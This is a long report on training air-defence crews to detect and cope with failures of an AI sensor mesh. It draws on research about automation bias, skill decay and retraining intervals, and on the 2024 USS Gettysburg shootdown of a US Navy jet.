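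In the main test, one engine began to lose power during the take-off run, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust, but they also had to work out how to land. If they flew too slowly with too much power on the good engine, they could not keep the aeroplane level. The pilots whose training had been unpredictable had taken longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood this test better and performed better in it. According to PsyPost, they used throttle and airspeed more effectively.

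The researchers also tested both groups on a problem that neither had practised. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots could detect this silent failure by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, climb, handling or ground speed. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they dealt with it. The researchers had expected no difference, because the practice had nothing to do with instruments. With only ten pilots in each group, they could also have missed a small difference.

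Unpredictable practice therefore helped pilots use what they had learned in a new situation, but there is no sign that it helped them notice a false instrument reading. A crew that has practised many announced failures may likewise reorganise well after a screen goes blank but still accept a false track, so it needs separate practice with silent failures.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of surprise and variety, because the same ten pilots had both. The group that seemed slower in training did better in the test, so a battalion that judges a course by how quickly crews find the fault during training could drop the more useful version.

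Manzey and colleagues compared three aids with different degrees of automation and found that people who had used the most automated one had trouble returning to manual work.

### Does knowing about AI help?

People who know a little about AI may trust it more than people who know nothing, which is a possible drawback of giving crews a course on how AI works instead of repeated simulator exercises, even though the course is cheaper. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

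Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were better calibrated, meaning that their readiness to accept the algorithm's advice was closer to what was warranted. The researchers had thought the opposite result equally possible, because officers who expect very fast battles might rely too heavily on a machine.

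West Point teaches its cadets about both AI and warfare, so the difference between them and the comparison group is encouraging evidence for education. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point; the academy selects its students. Only 45 per cent of the cadets invited completed the survey, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused the difference. The survey took about 12 minutes, and a wrong answer had no consequences, so the results are weak evidence of how a crew would decide under attack.

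Doctors with training in AI still made errors when its advice was wrong. In a trial described by AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, physicians who had taken an AI-literacy course diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. Half received correct suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average accuracy was 84.9 per cent in the first group and 73.3 per cent in the second. If the three cases with errors account for the whole gap, accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower.

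The trial shows that people who have learned about AI errors, and are free to reject the advice, can still miss them. AI-Rx concludes that automation bias is not an education problem, but the trial does not show this, because every physician had taken the course and an untrained group might have done even worse. Part of the gap also reflects the help that correct suggestions gave the other physicians.

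Experience with automation can mislead people. In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who learned about automated cars only by using them began to misuse or misunderstand the automation after a few trips. In another study they cite, drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to other, potentially less capable ones. A recruit who spends the first months training with a flawless simulated mesh may likewise expect a real one to be flawless. Instructors could prevent this by including a few failures early on, as long as the recruit already knows enough to understand them.

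### When practice teaches distrust

Every staged failure also gives a crew a reason to doubt the mesh when it is right, and failures affect trust disproportionately. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether that was the first or second failure they had experienced. Failures affected people more strongly than periods when the aid worked well, and the later experiments by Manzey and colleagues confirmed this.

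The number of failures in training can therefore distort a crew's expectations. Suppose a mesh mislabels one track in 1,000 in service, but instructors mislabel one in ten so that each exercise contains an error to find. A crew that learned the error rate from its exercises would overestimate it a hundredfold. If one member then spent 20 seconds checking each of 30 tracks, the checks would take ten minutes, and a real missile could arrive in that time.

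Some research suggests that this distrust would stay limited. In the Berlin experiments, people who had seen the aid miss faults still relied on its diagnoses. That reliance made false diagnoses harder to catch, but it shows that doubt about one function need not spread to the whole system. Bahner and colleagues note, however, that Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust did spread from one function to another. None of these experiments shows how many staged failures a crew can experience before it starts rejecting good information.

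Too little trust in automation measurably reduces its benefit. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own information as independent, although the two overlapped. A crew makes this second mistake if it counts a track's speed reading from the mesh and the mesh's "missile" label as two separate pieces of evidence, because both may come from the same faulty measurement.

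People can also trust AI too little and still not check it enough. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but made less effort when the AI's confidence score was high. Exercises should therefore include some false labels with high confidence scores and some correct labels with low ones. Otherwise crews may learn to rely on the score instead of checking.

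### Building a set of scenarios

The experiments most strongly support varying the kind of failure, because the benefits of practice were so specific to the failures practised. Crews should train on all four kinds of mesh failure, each in announced and silent versions. Both versions test how well a crew reorganises its work, but the silent one first tests whether the crew notices the failure.

The timing of failures should vary within and between exercises. When a false label appears with a new track, the crew has only a first impression to weigh against it, but if the label changes after the crew has treated the aircraft as friendly for three minutes, they have to give up a settled belief. Failures should also occur under both heavy and light workloads, because people can miss them under either, for different reasons.

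Instructors should not tell a crew beforehand which failure to expect. They can still say that some exercises contain one, since Landman's pilots knew that a malfunction was coming and benefited from not knowing which. A general warning also seems fair to soldiers whose careers may depend on the result. Instructors should run these exercises only in a simulator, because a staged false track on a live system could lead to a real launch.

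Some exercises should contain no failures, so that crews can practise relying on correct information and instructors can count how often crews reject a good track. A few should include a real attack that looks odd, such as a missile on an unusual path with a low confidence score. No experiment has established the best proportion of failure-free exercises. In the training that Bahner and colleagues found effective, the aid handled eight of ten faults correctly.

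### Why scenarios wear out

Hawley and Mares warn that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group. By then the trainees recognise it and begin to "game" it by playing for the ending they remember. If they know that the track from the north turns out to be an airliner, they can hold fire without weighing any evidence. Their scores then rise because they remember the scenario.

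Hawley and Mares give no data for the figure of three, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb from people who had watched many exercises. A striking scenario might no longer surprise a crew after one run. The rule also conflicts with another of their recommendations, that crews should get immediate feedback and another chance at whatever they did badly. Only the first run shows how the crew copes with the unexpected, but an instructor could use a second to let it correct its mistakes straight after the debrief, and a third, some time later, to see what it remembers.

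To make a scenario new, instructors have to change what goes wrong, when it happens or which evidence reveals it. If they change only the place names and call signs, so that the false track still appears in the twelfth minute and its speed still shows that it is false, the crew can reuse the old answer. Instructors who draw only on past accidents will eventually run out of ideas.

A method from systems engineering could give them more. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse how a person and an AI system can fail together. The analysis has five steps:

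1. Draw a diagram with the person's activities in one lane and the machine's in another.
2. Mark every point at which information passes from one lane to the other.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures at each point.
4. Turn each general failure into a specific one for the system in question.
5. Trace its causes backwards and its effects forwards through the diagram.

They illustrate it with an imaginary AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. When a controller reads the recommendation, the order might keep changing, make no sense, or take too long to understand. The same error might then lead the controller to ignore the system altogether or to follow it without understanding it, and both reactions are failures.

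An instructor could apply the same questions to the point where a mesh shows a track to a crew:

| Question about the output | What the crew could meet in an exercise | A poor response |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is it acceptable? | An aircraft type that the mesh often confuses with another | Accepting the usual label from habit |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | Wrong labels for one friendly type, correct labels for the rest | Distrusting every label equally |
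| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | Different labels for two nearly identical flights | Believing whichever came last |
| Stability: does a small change alter the output a lot? | A label that flips between drone and aeroplane as the object turns | Reacting to every change |
| Uncertainty: does the system report its confidence? | The same symbol for a strong and a weak detection | Giving both the same weight |
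| Robustness: what happens at the edge of its design conditions? | More and more errors as the weather worsens | Trusting it as much as on a clear day |

Crews also send information to the mesh. An operator might correct the false identity of a friendly aircraft without realising that the correction has not reached other units. The crew would then wrongly believe that its neighbours knew the aircraft was friendly. An exercise could test whether anyone checks this by radio.

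Larwood and colleagues wrote their method for designers who want to find risks before they build a system, and they say their list of failures is not exhaustive. Using the method to write training scenarios is an extension that they did not test. It starts from what the crew and the mesh exchange, so it can suggest failures that have not yet caused an accident, but it works only if the instructor knows how the mesh behaves.

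### A year's supply of failures

A simple plan can produce enough variety for a year. Each of the four kinds of failure can be announced or silent and can occur at one of three moments, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 variants, or two a month.

| Kind of failure | Announced version | Silent version |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The screen goes blank | No new data arrive, but the last picture stays on the screen |
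| Partial loss of coverage | The display marks a sector as unwatched | The sector simply looks empty |
| Late data | Each track carries an old time stamp | Old positions appear as current ones |
| Plausible but wrong output | A warning says that labels in one area are unreliable | A false label appears with high confidence |

The three moments could be before any suspicious track appears, while the crew is identifying one, and after it has settled on an identity but before it decides whether to fire. A silent loss of coverage at the first moment tests whether anyone questions why no tracks are appearing in a valley. At the third, the same loss could hide a second aircraft that would change the decision.

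Adding two levels of workload would double the number of variants to 48. Instructors can avoid this by making 12 of the 24 variants busy and 12 quiet. Each kind of failure has six variants, so three can take place in heavy traffic and three in light. As long as the busy variants do not all fall at the same moment, the crew cannot learn to associate failures with a full screen.

In one month, a crew might lose the whole air picture during a quiet spell and, two weeks later, see a false label that the mesh assigns with high confidence in heavy traffic. If the crew fights six simulated air battles a month, the other four could be free of failures. The schedule should look random to the crew, with both failures falling in the same week in some months. A battalion with several crews can give each a different schedule so that crews can't warn one another about what is coming.

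Each crew would meet each variant only once in the year, well within the limit of three uses. But after 12 months, a crew would know all four kinds of failure and might try to fit every oddity into one of them. Instructors would therefore need to replace some variants during the year with failures from outside the grid, such as a label that keeps flipping or a correction that never reaches the neighbouring unit. They could also combine two faults, so that after finding the late data, the crew still has to notice a false label.

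## How fast unused skills fade, and how often to retrain

A crew that handles a mesh failure well in January may handle it badly in June if it has not practised in between. Psychologists call this skill decay. The refresher interval is the time a unit allows between practice sessions for a given skill. Research on soldiers and pilots suggests that thinking skills, such as identifying aircraft, can fade noticeably within months, while skill at the controls lasts longer. None of this research covered crews with an AI sensor mesh, so it provides no validated refresher interval for them, but a unit can estimate one from its own test scores.

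### Pooled results from many studies

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled results from 53 articles. For each result, the researchers subtracted people's scores at the end of training from their scores after a gap without practice, then divided the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. A change of −1 means the average person now scores below about five-sixths of a freshly trained group.

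| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

In the table, people seem to lose more in two weeks than in three months, probably because each row comes from different studies with different tasks. The table therefore doesn't show how any one skill fades over time. Half the results come from gaps of a week or less, and 88 per cent of the data came from laboratories. Arthur and colleagues write that after a year people performed at less than 92 per cent of their earlier level, but a difference in standard deviations can't be converted into a percentage that way. A change of −1.27 standard deviations puts the average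 person at about the tenth percentile of the freshly trained group.

The type of task made a clearer difference. Performance fell by 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which involve perceiving, solving problems and deciding. Accuracy fell by 1.00 and speed by only 0.32, though few of the results measured speed. A crew short of practice might therefore still work quickly through an engagement but make more mistakes, which an instructor who only timed the crew would miss.

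A much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy declined by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and in speed after about 13 months. For example, a soldier whose accuracy rose from 40 to 80 per cent during a course would be down to about 60 per cent 6.5 months later.

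That figure is too long to use as a refresher interval for a mesh crew. A crew that has lost half of what it learned has probably been below standard for some time. Identifying an aircraft from conflicting evidence is also mainly a cognitive task, and in the 1998 analysis performance declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones.

Losses may be smaller in real jobs than in laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found an average loss of 0.38, with no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap in practice. Because the results vary so much, a unit cannot take its retraining interval directly from a meta-analysis.

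### Pilots who could still fly but lost their place

Like mesh crews, airline pilots work constantly, but automation does much of the work they once did by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full flight simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours, including 623 in the previous year.

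The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display that showed them which control movements to make, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with the basic instruments alone, yet the group's instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact. During arrivals, the pilots did not make significantly more course, speed or altitude errors by hand than on autopilot.

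The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. All had learned the older radio-beacon method, but none still practised it. All but one could tune the equipment, so they had not forgotten the procedure. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error. Their difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next.

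Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and introduced three instrument faults, which made them silent failures.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Compared other instruments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

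Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not work out which instrument was wrong. All five pilots who failed to compare altimeters strayed from their altitude. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Mentally following what the computer is doing may help pilots keep their skills, though a correlation among 16 people cannot establish this.

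Casner and colleagues also tested each pilot only once and had no earlier scores, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost or show that automation was the cause. They cite a classic study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that did compare pilots' skills after training to proficiency with their skills after four months without flying. The pilots' control skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills deteriorated significantly.

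### Doctors after three months with AI

Medicine offers a more direct comparison of people's work before and after AI arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. From late 2021, the doctors had an AI system that marked suspicious areas on the screen, but they used it in only some examinations.

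The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have changed, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. It also cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort. Doctors used to having a machine point things out might have searched less carefully without it, even if they still knew how. An air-defence unit would need to know which had happened, because a crew that has only stopped looking carefully may need just a reminder that the mesh is off, rather than the retraining that lost skill requires.

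### The US Army's forgetting score

*User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) describes a method that researchers built for the US Army to predict how quickly soldiers forget a task. Someone who knows the task answers up to ten questions about it. Each answer carries points, and a low total means that soldiers will forget the task quickly. A printed table converts the total into the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do the task after a given number of weeks or months.

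The example below scores an invented task, identifying an aircraft by hand after the mesh fails. The points for each answer come from the manual, but the answers are assumptions.

| Question | Without a written aid | With an excellent aid |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a job or memory aid? | 0 | 1 |
| How good is it? | Skip | 56 |
| How many steps are there? | 12 (six to ten) | Skip |
| Must the steps follow a set order? | 0 (some must) | Skip |
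| Can soldiers tell from the task itself that they are doing it right? | 11 (for a few steps) | Skip |
| Is there a time limit? | 0 (hard to meet) | 0 |
| How much thinking does it take? | 3 (complex) | 3 |
| How many facts must they memorise? | 13 (four to eight) | 20 (none) |
| How hard are the facts to remember? | 12 (somewhat) | 34 (none to remember) |
| How much hand skill does it take? | 0 (a little) | 0 |
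| **Total** | **51** | **114** |

In the manual's example, 36 per cent of soldiers can still do a 140-point task after 16 weeks. Only 45 per cent can still do a 120-point task after two weeks. By this method, most soldiers would fail the invented task within two weeks, even with the aid. The aid still more than doubles the task's score, so a good checklist beside the screen may help as much as extra training sessions. But the manual warns that aids help less with higher thought processes, and a crew with 20 seconds to decide has little time to read.

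*Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985) reports a test of the method on about 140 artillery soldiers, who learned 22 tasks and took tests at two-month intervals. The correlation between predicted and actual results was about 0.90. That is strong, but a correlation shows only that the predictions rose and fell with the results, so they could all have been too low.

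Later reviewers concluded that the method's predictions were too low. Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation noted that soldiers remembered more than it predicted, and that the gap widened with time. They also criticised it for leaving out how well soldiers had originally learned the task. The method is therefore better for deciding which tasks to refresh first than for setting a retraining date. Its developers also worked with set procedures, such as soldiers' standard drills, and judging whether a track is false is a different kind of task.

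### Making practice last

Crews can slow forgetting by spreading practice over several days or weeks instead of packing it into one session. Rose and colleagues reviewed earlier Army research and found that spacing out repetitions and adding tests during training both helped soldiers remember.

Overlearning means continuing to practise after reaching the required standard. If a crew first identifies every track correctly on its fourth attempt, two more attempts would be 50 per cent overlearning. The evidence that it reduces forgetting is mixed. Arthur and colleagues cite an experiment in which soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun forgot less. They also cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a moderate benefit. Their own analysis found a small benefit, but only 30 results included the necessary information. In the artillery test, extra training had no systematic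 effect.

Overlearning probably suits fixed procedures, such as switching to the backup radio, better than decisions, because a crew that repeats the same false track soon remembers the answer. To practise the decision, the crew has to recall the skill after a gap, without being told which skill it needs. An instructor could put a conflicting IFF reply into a new scenario six weeks after the IFF lesson, without mentioning IFF in the briefing.

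The Australian researchers warn that trainees can come to rely on constant feedback and do worse when it stops. If a simulator flashed red whenever a crew accepted a false label, the crew would learn to wait for the flash. Instructors can instead hold their comments until the debrief.

Crews should also practise in conditions close to those they will face. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when people were retested in conditions similar to their training and 2.07 when the conditions differed, though only four results came from different conditions. A crew that always refreshes its skills in a quiet classroom may do much worse in a vehicle at night.

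### Rules for pilots, controllers and air-defence crews

Aviation regulators have for decades limited how long pilots can go without practice. Casner and colleagues report that under the American rules in 2014, a pilot who flew by sight and carried no passengers could go almost two years without flying, while a pilot who flew on instruments, which takes more thought, could go only six months. The shorter limit is consistent with the finding that cognitive skills fade faster.

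Rules for professionals are stricter. US regulations require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, and simulator landings can count. Under the traditional scheme, a captain also takes a proficiency check every 12 months, with another check or a simulator course in between. In the European Union, Regulation 2015/340 allows an air traffic controller to spend at most 90 days away from a position. It also requires refresher training that covers abnormal and emergency situations, but permission to work a position can last up to three years before renewal.

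| Job | Minimum recent activity | Checks or refresher training |
|---|---|---|
| US airline captain | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | A check or simulator course about every six months |
| EU air traffic controller | No more than 90 days away from the position | Refresher training and assessment within three years at most |
| Patriot crew in the battalion described in 2007 | None stated | "Periodic", with no interval given |

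The last row comes from the training programme that Hawley and Mares describe. The battalion's documents called air-battle skills "highly perishable", but its published outline did not say how often crews had to refresh them. For recruits, Hawley and Mares consider it particularly important to go over the basics again if more than a month passes between the end of the initial course and the start of crew training.

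The 90-day rule covers absences, because controllers handle real traffic every working day. A mesh crew can be at its screens every day and still go a year without working in degraded mode. If a mesh unit borrowed the 90-day figure, it would need to count days since the crew last worked without the mesh.

### How a unit could set its own interval

A unit can estimate how often to retrain from three numbers: the crew's score just after training, its score some time later, and the lowest score the unit will accept. In an invented example, crews identify 95 per cent of test tracks correctly just after training and 85 per cent after 90 days without practice, and the standard is 80 per cent.

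The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which a score falls by the same proportion every day. The time until it reaches the standard is then:

90 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ ln(0.95 ÷ 0.85) = about 139 days

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, a standard calculator function. If the score had dropped to 75 per cent after 90 days instead, the crew would have fallen to the 80 per cent standard after about 65 days. The unit should repeat the calculation for each essential skill.

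| Skill | After training | After 90 days | Reaches 0.80 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tracks by voice | 0.95 | 0.90 | 286 days |
| Searching a sector without the mesh | 0.95 | 0.85 | 139 days |
| Identifying an aircraft from conflicting evidence | 0.95 | 0.75 | 65 days |

The retraining interval depends on the essential skill that fades fastest, because a crew that can search and report but cannot identify an aircraft is not ready. In this example, the unit would have to retrain crews within 65 days. Crews could practise identification every 60 days, add searching at every second session and voice reports at every fourth, and stay within all three limits.

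How long a skill lasts depends heavily on the assumed shape of the forgetting curve. According to the Australian researchers, most experts think a power curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens, fits forgetting better. In one such curve, the score is proportional to (1 + days) raised to a negative power. If that curve passes through the same two test scores, the identification skill would fall below standard after about 26 days instead of 65, while the searching skill would last almost three years instead of 139 days.

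Two scores are therefore not enough. A unit with 12 crews could test four after 30 days, four after 60 and four after 90, and see when the scores fall below the standard. It should use different crews each time, because each test is also practice and retesting the same crews would make the skill seem to last longer. With so few crews, the scores will be rough. If the true 90-day score for identification could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, the exponential estimate ranges from 51 to 90 days, and a cautious unit would choose 51.

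Also, when the average score is exactly 0.80, perhaps half the crews are already below it. The unit could base the retraining interval on its weaker crews, or require that nine crews in ten still meet the standard when retraining is due.

Refreshing too early also wastes training time. The US Army Research Institute pointed out that soldiers who still remember a task could be learning something new, while those who have waited too long may need complete retraining instead of a brief session. The unit should recalculate the interval after each round, because it may lengthen as crews gain experience. The Australian researchers' model predicts that people forget more slowly after relearning, and they found some limited evidence for this.

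### Turnover, instructors and simulator time

The calculation assumes that the same people return for each session. Hawley and Mares describe Army units as "turbulent places" with too many demands on their time. If a unit replaced a third of its soldiers each year, at a steady rate and regardless of crew, about 77 per cent of its four-person crews would still have all their original members after 60 days, but only about 20 per cent would after a year. A new member may be skilled but has not practised dividing up the sky with the rest of the crew. A crew should therefore have a short extra session when its membership changes, regardless of the regular training schedule.

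The availability of instructors and simulators also limits how often crews can retrain. If each of 12 crews has a four-hour session every 60 days, with two instructors and a simulator operator, the unit needs 288 simulator hours and 864 staff hours a year. Alternating four-hour sessions with two-hour sessions on identification alone would cut both figures by a quarter. The schedule also needs to allow for delays. If crews fall below standard after 65 days and train every 60, a week-long simulator breakdown would leave some of them below standard before their next session.

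Velling (2025), in *Train, Adapt, Repeat*, reports that NATO stopped basic training for controllers on its AWACS radar aircraft for a month during the 1999 Kosovo war and needed almost two years to clear the backlog. He adds that instructors often have administrative work and must keep up their own qualifications, and that even a basic exercise needs an instructor, a simulator and people to run it.

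Velling's solution is a laptop program with an AI tutor that lets students practise simple interceptions alone. In a 2022 competition, US Air National Guard crews used such a system to control 336 practice missions in 65 hours of staff time. He estimates that a standard simulator would have taken 756 hours, but he works for Vectrona, which makes such training tools. The comparison also doesn't measure how much anyone learned or remembered, only how many missions were completed. Laptops may suit individual thinking skills, such as estimating an aircraft's present position from late data, and leave the simulator free for whole crews.

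Crews could also get some practice on duty at almost no cost. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their skills by following the automation more actively, though they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails. On a quiet watch, one member of a mesh crew could cover the label on a friendly or civilian track, identify the aircraft from its speed, height, course and IFF reply, and then check the answer against the label. Nobody has tested this with air-defence crews, but it would at least give them something to do besides watch. It would not prepare them for false sensor data, because the speed and height also come from the mesh.

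## USS Gettysburg in 2024: a cruiser shoots down a US Navy jet

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg mistook two US Navy F/A-18F fighters over the Red Sea for cruise missiles and fired at both. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. Nobody died. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment and its data link had been unreliable for weeks, but the sailors on watch thought both were working.

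The Gettysburg had Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes had carried 36 years earlier, rather than an AI sensor mesh. But its crew, like a crew with a mesh, relied on a picture that software had assembled from several sensors and radio networks. The case shows what can happen when people work in degraded mode without knowing it.

### What the Navy published

The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, together with three others on mishaps involving the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes. The cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the carrier strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts). The group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for stepping in firmly when a colleague is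 about to make a mistake.

The report is 152 pages long, according to Marine Corps Times (2025), but the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions. Most of the public detail comes from passages journalists quoted.

These passages corrected the first official account. US Central Command had said that the jet had just flown off the Truman (Fortune, 2024), but it was coming in to land. The command also mentioned only one aircraft at first (Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

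### Six and a half hours

The Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had joined it on 18 December. The cruiser directed air defence for the whole group. Since October 2023, the Houthis, an Iran-backed force in Yemen, had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times.

The times below come from Marine Corps Times and all appear to be in Greenwich Mean Time. Yemen is three hours ahead, so the cruiser fired at about 2.25 a.m. local time.

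| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman launches its first strikes on Houthi targets |
| About 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the radio network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
| During the evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and commanders reassign some strike jets to defend the ships |
| Before 23:25 | The jets start returning, a new team takes over the cruiser's combat information centre, and a helicopter lands on the cruiser |
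| 23:25 to 23:26 | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets. A military lawyer on the group's staff notices friendly tracks where there had supposedly been a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| About 23:30 | Almost five minutes after the first report, the staff's battle watch captain has only now ordered anyone to stop |

The group was really under attack, and spent several hours defending itself against anti-ship cruise missiles and attack drones, according to Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. The first jet's crew had also been looking for a drone, and thought the cruiser was firing at it until the missile turned towards them.

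The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then another missile coming, and used their afterburners to try to outrun it. The missile's motor burned out, and the crew told investigators that it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. It is unclear whether the ship also tried to stop that missile. Fine Day Radio says the ship did, while The Washington Times says only that the missile deactivated before impact. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

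### Which aids were working

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report most extensively about the equipment. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the same account of the radars and IFF.

| Aid | What it normally provides | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Automatic replies from friendly aircraft | Malfunctioning, after weeks of intermittent faults |
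| Link 16 | Shared tracks, and each aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Back after the outage, but investigators still listed a fault in the aircraft's reports |
| The cruiser's main radar | Tracks all round the ship | Working, with reduced coverage for the helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A view from above | Overhead, with radar problems |
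| Voice radio | Direct contact with pilots and the carrier | Working, though some messages went unacknowledged |

Because of the IFF faults, old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the military's encrypted Mode 5 did not appear, and IFF data did not match the tracks that the ship shared with others. The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown seems to conflict with its own account of the IFF malfunction and with the investigators' explanation of their verdict, which cited the "deficient condition" of the IFF and Link 16 equipment.

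The helicopter landing caused an announced loss of coverage, because the ship had to reduce its radar deliberately. The IFF fault is harder to classify because only some of the crew knew about it. Several sailors told investigators that the equipment often failed. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the team that had just come on watch did not know about the malfunction, so it was a silent failure for the people who had to decide.

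Had the crew known about the faults, the missing signals would have been weaker evidence against the aircraft. In an invented example, IFF and Link 16 each fail to show one friendly aircraft in 100, independently of each other. Both would miss the same aircraft only once in 10,000 times, so a contact that neither recognised would look very suspicious. If each missed half of all friendly aircraft, both would miss one in four. A crew that expects the first failure rate but has the second will treat two equipment faults as two pieces of evidence against the aircraft.

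### How two jets became missiles

The cruiser's crew also had a poor idea of which aircraft should be in the air. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes. According to the passage The Aviationist quotes, people across the watch team did not understand the timing, the plan for aircraft to leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. Nobody had circulated the air-defence briefing to every unit involved. The evening reassignment of strike jets surprised the captain, who called superiors to voice concern.

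As the jets came back, people aboard the Gettysburg concluded that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two were still in the air and appeared on the screen as "unknown". After hours of real attacks, the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Each step in that reasoning depended on the previous one. If the crew had known two jets were still out, it would have had reason to think that two unknown contacts approaching the carrier were friendly. If it had known the IFF was faulty, it would have had less reason to believe the contacts were unfriendly. The crew knew neither fact, and the reduced radar coverage left it less time to watch how the contacts behaved.

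The Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 was also returning to base without a visible IFF reply. CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute for aerospace studies, compares the two cases. The Gettysburg's crew had much better communications than the isolated Patriot battery and could have asked the carrier how many jets were still in the air.

### Who spoke up, and who decided

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available. They also wrote that the captain had "low situational awareness", that the team in the combat information centre could not restore it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited the options.

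According to the report, people across the strike group had enough time and enough information to prevent the shootdown, including "multiple data points" that indicated friendly aircraft. Public accounts do not list those data points or give the number of seconds the captain had, so the finding is hard to check. Investigators who know that a contact was friendly can easily pick out the signs of it, but the crew saw them among signs of an attack that had been going on for hours.

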